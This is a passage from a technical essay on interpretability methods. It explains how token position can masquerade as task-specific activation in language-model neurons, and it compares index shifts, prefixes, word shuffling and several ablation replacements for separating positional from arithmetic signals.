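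Rounding can also produce a false effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, shifted the indices in Llama-2-7B and found that attention changed in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The change came mostly from the first token and grew with the length of the text. In 16-bit runs by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the rotary models stayed within about 2 points of their usual accuracy, but the ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024. Index-shift tests should therefore use 32-bit arithmetic. On a rotary model, they are then also useful for checking the software, because any neuron that changes by more than rounding error indicates a bug.

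Prefixes still work on rotary models because they change how many tokens the model can attend to. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows that in an untrained model, the token at position $i$ gives each visible token an average weight of about $1/i$, with or without rotary encoding. For the last token of the baker problem, a 30-token prefix lowers that weight from about 0.026 to 0.015. Training makes attention far less even, but the unit that Yu and colleagues studied in Mistral-7B still seemed to follow a token's place under the causal mask rather than its index.

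In GPT-2 or OPT, using both methods can show where a neuron gets its positional signal. A neuron that depends on the position vectors should respond to an index shift, while one that depends on the causal mask should respond only to a prefix. The shift has to be small enough that the model can still do the task, which rules out a shift of 256 for most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A model without any position encoding, such as Kimi K3, has no index to shift, so only a prefix can be used.

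### Reordering sentences and shuffling words

Two texts can ask the same question with their sentences in a different order:

*Ana gave the key to Ben. Ben lives in Leeds. Who has the key?*

*Ben lives in Leeds. Ana gave the key to Ben. Who has the key?*

Both prompts have 17 tokens and the same answer, but "gave" moves from position 2 to position 7, so its distance from the last token falls from 15 to 10. A neuron that responds to any recent verb of giving could change between them, while one that represents who has the key should stay roughly the same. P can't change if the read site is the last token, because both prompts end at position 17. Reordering therefore controls for layout and relative position. It tests absolute position only if the read site moves too, for example if the researcher records activations at "gave".

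Reordering the sentences must not change the answer. If Ana gives the key to Ben and Ben gives it to Cara, swapping the two sentences can change who ends up with the key. Pronouns can also cause problems. In the baker problem, "She packed them" makes little sense before the sentence about the rolls. It is safest to write sentences that work in any order, then check that the model still answers correctly.

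Shuffling a prompt's words removes the task but keeps the length. If the researcher shuffles each of the 200 prompts in the running example, the arithmetic prompts are still longer on average, so P's difference between the families is still 0.6. T's difference should fall to zero if T responds only to intact arithmetic problems. Like P, a neuron that responds to digits keeps its difference, because the shuffled prompts contain the same digits. A difference that survives shuffling is therefore evidence that a neuron responds to position or vocabulary, and prefixes can help separate those two.

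If the difference disappears after shuffling, the result is harder to interpret. Language models see little scrambled prose in training, and Haviv and colleagues found that their predictions get much worse on it. A neuron may activate less on such text because it responds to grammatical sentences of any kind. To check this, one can shuffle prompts unrelated to arithmetic and see whether the neuron's activation falls there too. Shuffling only within sentences is milder and leaves each sentence's content roughly in place.

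Shuffling should leave the first and last tokens in place. If the last token moves, the read site holds a full stop in one version and a noun in the other. The researcher also has to recount the tokens after shuffling, because capital letters and spaces affect how a tokenizer splits a word.

### Addition in symbols, text and code

Some studies look for the neurons behind one operation in prompts with very different wording. Changing the wording also moves the read site, though not in a controlled way. A neuron found in both short and long formats is less likely to depend on one range of positions.

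Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They tested three Llama-3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and took all readings at the last token. The formats differ substantially in length, and they did not control for absolute position.

Its method of choosing neurons gives some protection anyway. It doesn't compare average activations between tasks. For each neuron, it first estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron had the activation it has on a "corrupt" prompt:

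$$\text{effect} \approx \left(a^{\text{corrupt}} - a^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $m$ measures the shift from the right answer to the wrong one. The researchers then made the replacement for the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer and kept the best 200. These models store every number up to 999 as one token. If the corrupt prompt differs only in its numbers, as seems likely, both prompts have the same length, and a purely positional neuron has the same activation in each. The bracket is then zero, so the neuron scores nothing.

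Some of the top neurons were the same in all three formats, and the relative overlap was greatest with about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

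This is good evidence that the shared neurons carry the result in every format, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation of why the model fails. Copying activations that already encode the right answer could fix an error whatever its cause. The shared neurons also don't behave identically across formats. The researchers sorted them by the kinds of rule that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* had described, such as responding to results in a certain range. Among the addition neurons, 54 per cent fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the other operations. Differences in position or wording could account for some of that variation. Placing each format at the same few positions would help separate the two effects.

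### Sums, hours, months and weekdays

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and only later turns 14 into February. The addition happens at the last token, in the MLP block of layer 18.

To find the neurons responsible, the team first learned a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. If they copy the model's state along these directions from one prompt to another, the second prompt's answer changes accordingly. They then scored each neuron in layer 18 by the share of its output vector that lies along those directions:

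$$\omega_u = \frac{\lVert R^\top w^{\text{out}}_u \rVert}{\lVert w^{\text{out}}_u \rVert}$$

The columns of $R$ are the directions, which are orthonormal. For addition, 28 neurons (about 0.2 per cent of the layer) scored above 0.4, a cut-off the team chose by eye. Separate searches found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The score uses only weights, so a long prompt can't raise it by changing a neuron's activation. The prompts do affect which directions the method finds, but those within each task share one template, so their lengths are nearly constant and position is unlikely to be mistaken for the answer.

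The table shows the model's accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero, and with only those 28 left working in layer 18. The cyclic tasks use offsets of up to one full cycle. In the second column, each word, number, punctuation mark and line break counts as one token.

| Task | Approximate position of last token | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
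| Addition | 4 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 13 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 13 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 36 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Feucht and colleagues don't report moving the same prompt to other positions. Their results are still hard to explain by position, because the neurons respond to the sum. One neuron fires for odd sums, and others repeat their pattern every 5 or 10. A purely positional neuron would give the same reading for almost every prompt in a template. The patterns are also similar across the four tasks, even though the prompts end at about token 4 in one and token 36 in another.

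The results on new wordings are less clear. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy from 95.2 to 50.0 per cent on one rephrased weekday question. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model's accuracy was only 39.5 per cent. It fell to 23.0 per cent without the 28 neurons and to 20.3 per cent with only those 28, so the rest of the layer mattered at least as much there. New wordings change the length, layout and vocabulary together, so we can't tell from these figures which change is responsible.

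*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. It used 10 million prompts, mostly web pages, encyclopaedia articles and mathematical text, to look for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together. In the same Llama model, it found a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that the model needs for addition in ordinary prose. In one text reporting 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, removing the group changed the model's next word from "three" to "four". Prose like this varies far more in length and layout than a template does.

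The templates that Feucht and colleagues used all end within roughly the first 40 tokens, so they can't show whether the 28 neurons do the same job 500 tokens into a document. A crossed test would be easy to run: put each sum after passages of several lengths and check whether the odd-sum neuron still fires for odd sums and not for even ones.

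## Testing the remaining neurons by removal

Some neurons will still distinguish arithmetic from possession after the researcher matches the prompts by length and moves them to other positions. This shows that the neurons respond to something other than position, but not that the model uses them for arithmetic. Later layers may not use a neuron's output, or other neurons may supply the same information. Removing the neurons, called ablation, tests whether the model's arithmetic depends on them.

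Ablation can't replace the earlier controls, because a model may need its position neurons too. Position units were among the most important in Bau and colleagues' translation models, and Wilam found that a cruder baseline selected neurons whose removal did more damage. A researcher who tested only arithmetic could mistake such damage for the loss of arithmetic neurons.

### A contrast search that failed the removal test

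Jamaa and colleagues tested selection by contrast on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same false-belief and arithmetic contrasts as AlKhamissi and colleagues. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all the tokens of a prompt. They then ranked the units by Welch's $t$ and set the top 1 per cent to zero. As controls, they zeroed the bottom 1 per cent and, separately, 15 random sets of the same size.

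They then gave the models multiple-choice questions. Three benchmarks tested false beliefs, one (MATH) tested mathematics in text, and two tested reasoning about images. The results went against the method in three ways:

- Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the controls on any benchmark.
- On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones.
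- On all three false-belief benchmarks, removing the units selected for arithmetic did more damage than removing the units selected for false beliefs.

The second result is less surprising given how the paper selects the bottom units. It describes them as the least activated, but they are the units with the lowest $t$. A unit whose activation doesn't depend on the difficulty of a sum has a $t$ near zero. A unit with a very negative $t$ responds more to easy sums than to hard ones, and there is no reason to expect a model to do well on mathematics without it.

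Position could also have put important units at the bottom of the ranking by $t$. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the hard sums are longer, so a unit with a huge activation at the first token has a lower mean on them and a very negative $t$. Such activations usually come with heavy attention to the first token, which models seem to depend on. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that blocking attention to the beginning-of-text token severely impaired arithmetic.

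This is only a guess, because Jamaa and colleagues don't report token counts or test which units follow position. It would be easy to check. Liu's token counts suggest that Qwen2.5, which accounts for 5 of the 11 language models, splits numbers into digits, while Llama 3 keeps three-digit numbers whole. If length is the cause, removing the bottom units should do more damage in the Qwen models.

Other possible explanations are that ten stories per family are too few, or that most of these models have no specialised units for these abilities. The kind of unit may matter too. Jamaa and colleagues zeroed coordinates of each layer's output, which discards everything that the embedding and all earlier layers added there, whereas zeroing an MLP neuron removes only what that neuron adds. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches in a test of grammar.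 Removing selected layer-output units did no more damage than removing random ones, whereas removing selected attention and MLP units reduced accuracy by about 3 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for random ones. But removing the layer-output units did more damage when a priming sentence came first, so they had some relevance.

Other ways of selecting neurons have worked better. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, for six tasks in five models. Removing the neurons selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing the neurons selected for the other tasks did. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the gap was only about 1 to 5 points. Like Naganna and colleagues, they compared each prompt with a minimally altered version, so a purely positional neuron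 scores zero if the two prompts are the same length. Jamaa and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust selection by contrast, at least with their stimuli, but not to give up on finding task neurons.

### What to put in place of an activation

The most common way to remove a neuron is to set its activation to zero. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average activation over a set of texts, and resampling uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways any of these replacements can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats one input as if it were another or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

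Neuron P is 0 up to token 40 and 1 afterwards. Setting it to zero at token 60 removes its signal and also gives later layers the signal for an early token, which is an example of spoofing.

Spoofing can account for most of the measured damage. For each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that least damaged the model's performance at completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, this constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the mean. They attribute the extra damage from the other three methods entirely to spoofing.

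The ranking of the methods varies between studies. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of half the units inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. Next-token accuracy fell from 60 per cent to 48 per cent with zeros, to 50 per cent with means, and to between 18 and 27 per cent with activations resampled from random or generated text. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zeros because means gave more variable results.

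The choice between setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average matters less when that average is close to zero. In five of the seven models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.99. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. Position neurons are harder to test this way because their typical activation changes along the text, so no single constant is typical at every position.

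### Replacing a neuron with its average at the same position

Zeros, overall means and ordinary resampling remove a neuron's response to position along with its response to the text. To separate them, a researcher can replace the activation at position $t$ with the neuron's average at that position in neutral text, $\mu_u(t)$:

$$n_u(t) \;\rightarrow\; \mu_u(t)$$

This keeps the positional part and removes the rest. The opposite replacement removes the positional part and keeps the response to the text:

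$$n_u(t) \;\rightarrow\; n_u(t) - \mu_u(t) + \bar\mu_u$$

where $\bar\mu_u$ is the average over all positions. The table applies each method to three neurons from the running example, at the last token of an arithmetic prompt that ends after token 40. The neutral texts are 80 tokens long.

| Neuron | Original activation | Zero | Overall mean | Mean at the same position | Positional part removed |
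|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (position only) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T (task only) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M (both) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Replacing each neuron's activation with its same-position mean leaves P unchanged, so doing this to P can't harm the model's performance. T loses its whole response, and M loses the half that comes from arithmetic.

The overall mean also depends on the length of the neutral texts. With texts of 2,000 tokens, P's mean would be 0.98 instead of 0.5. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) found a related effect in a method that classifies attention heads using averages computed from random words. Performance fell drastically when the random text was longer than the actual prompt, which suggests that the averages carried positional information.

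The closest published method is Mamidanna and colleagues' context-aware mean ablation. It replaces the whole residual stream vector at a token with its average over other prompts that have the same token in the same position. They applied it to the early layers of Llama-3-8B while the model added three numbers. The model answered almost as well with nearly half of its layers treated this way, so it doesn't need to combine the numbers until about the middle layers. Simpler replacements, such as passing the embedding straight through, did not preserve its performance. This suggests that position-matched averages do little harm of their own, although the study replaced whole vectors, not single neurons, and its prompts followed fixed templates.

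Replacing a neuron's activations with averages removes the task effect only if the averages don't contain it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) replaced vectors at chosen positions with averages over 200 trials, 50 for each of four possible outcomes, so that the average favoured no outcome. Averages over the running example's unbalanced prompts would fail here, as they did for subtraction, because T's average after token 40 would be 0.8, which would restore most of the signal the researcher meant to remove. Averaging over neutral text avoids this, as does averaging over an equal number of prompts from both tasks at every position.

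Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also give the neuron a value it never normally has. If the activation at some position is 1 in 30 per cent of texts and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.3. Using the activation from a random neutral text at the same position avoids this problem but makes the results noisier.

### A proposed comparison

No published study appears to have combined these replacements with a separate set of position neurons, so the following design is a proposal.

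1. Collect new arithmetic and possession prompts with the same token lengths and layout, on which the intact model is about equally accurate.
2. Choose equally many candidate neurons, position neurons and random neurons. Select the position neurons on neutral text, over the positions that the prompts occupy.
3. Replace each set with its overall means, then with its same-position means. Leave the first token alone.
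4. Measure the loss on both tasks, using the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy.

The random neurons should come from the same layers as the candidates. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found the first layer the most sensitive to ablation, so a control drawn from the whole model could make early-layer candidates look special. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched its random neurons by layer and drew them five times. More draws make it less likely that a candidate set will do the most damage just by chance. That probability is 1 in 16 with 15 random sets and 1 in 100 with 99.

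Position neurons are harder to match to the candidates by layer, because in GPT-2 they are concentrated in the first three layers, while the candidates may be much later. In that case, the position neurons need their own random control, and the researcher should compare how far the effect of removing each set exceeds the effect of removing its control.

The position neurons are worth including in the removal test because arithmetic may depend more on position than possession questions do. Suppose that replacing the candidates with their overall means lowers accuracy by 20 points on arithmetic and 12 on possession, while replacing random neurons lowers it by 2 points on each. If replacing the position neurons lowers accuracy by 18 points on arithmetic and 10 on possession, both they and the candidates show a gap of 8 points between the tasks, so the gap is not evidence that the candidates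 are arithmetic neurons.

A set of neurons whose removal does more damage overall will also tend to produce larger gaps between tasks. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, controlled for this in a study of grammar. They chose 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer for their unusual input distributions and set negative inputs to those neurons' activation functions to zero. They then did the same to neurons with ordinary distributions, adding more until the model's perplexity on general text had risen equally, which took about 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the unusual neurons did much more harm to grammar, but altering the ordinary ones raised the error rate on other benchmarks more, by about 11 points on average compared with 4. Overall damage can't explain both differences, because they go in opposite directions. A study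 of arithmetic could likewise remove more position neurons until the general damage matches that from removing the candidate neurons.

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern of results for the candidate neurons. In the table, "loss" means a loss clearly larger than removing random neurons causes.

| Loss with overall means | Loss with same-position means | Likeliest reading |
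|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | Arithmetic only | The model uses the neurons' response to the text for arithmetic |
| Both tasks | Neither task | The model uses their positional signal for both tasks |
| Arithmetic only | Neither task | Arithmetic depends more on their positional signal |
| Both tasks | Both tasks | They respond to something that both tasks need, such as grammar or the answer format |
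| Neither task | Neither task | There is no evidence that the model needs them |

Neurons that fit the first pattern might only respond to digits, rather than add or subtract. A third task that contains numbers but no arithmetic, such as copying the second number in a list, would help distinguish these possibilities. Neurons that fit the last pattern may still be useful. Gurnee and colleagues point out that models often have redundant paths for the same computation, so removing one may have little effect.

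### When the task depends on position

These controls may sometimes remove part of the task. A model can't name the third letter of a word without tracking which letter is third. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), removing the 100 most influential neurons for a given letter position from Llama-3-8B lowered spelling accuracy substantially for the third and later letters, but only modestly for the first two. Length is part of the task when a model is asked for text of a set length, and *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found information about output length in the attention outputs of the second layer. Order often matters in false-belief stories too, because a character's belief about where an object is depends on whether they left before or after someone moved it.

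These tasks do depend on position, as the objection says, but usually not on the position that confounds a contrast. The confound is the absolute position of the read site, which differs between families because one family's prompts are longer. The baker problem has the same answer whether it ends at token 38 or token 68. In the other cases, the model needs a relative position, such as a letter's place in a word or an event's place in a story. Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, suggests that models may compute such positions by counting from a nearby anchor, such as a full stop or line break. Adding text before the task leaves these relative positions unchanged, so it can remove the confound without disturbing the task.

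Position is a step in the computation if giving the model a false position changes its answer in a predictable way. Consider this prompt:

*The red light flashed. The blue light flashed. Which light flashed last?*

The researcher can exchange the positional parts of a set of neurons between the first two sentences without changing the words. If the answer changes from blue to red, the model uses those neurons to order the events. The same exchange should not change the answer to a question such as "How many lights flashed?" Similarly, in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the character count with the count from another position changed whether the model broke the line.

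Causing a predicted wrong answer is better evidence of what a neuron does than causing a general loss of accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compared shifting the values of units with zeroing them, using Spanish grammatical gender. Shifting 50 selected units made the model produce the right word in the wrong gender in 37 per cent of cases, while zeroing the same units never did. In some of the paper's tests, zeroing units from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing them from the top, much as it did on MATH.

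A neuron's label should separate what the neuron responds to from what the model uses it for. A neuron that tracks a sentence's place in stories, recipes and code is a position neuron, even if the model can't order events without it. "Event-order neuron" would be accurate only if the neuron responded to the order of events and not to the place of other sentences. For a neuron like M, "arithmetic neuron" and "position neuron" are both incomplete. A better description is "responds to arithmetic and to absolute position", along with the size of each effect, their interaction and the range of positions tested. If same-position replacement harms arithmetic but not the matched task, the researcher can add that the model uses the neuron's response to the text for arithmetic.
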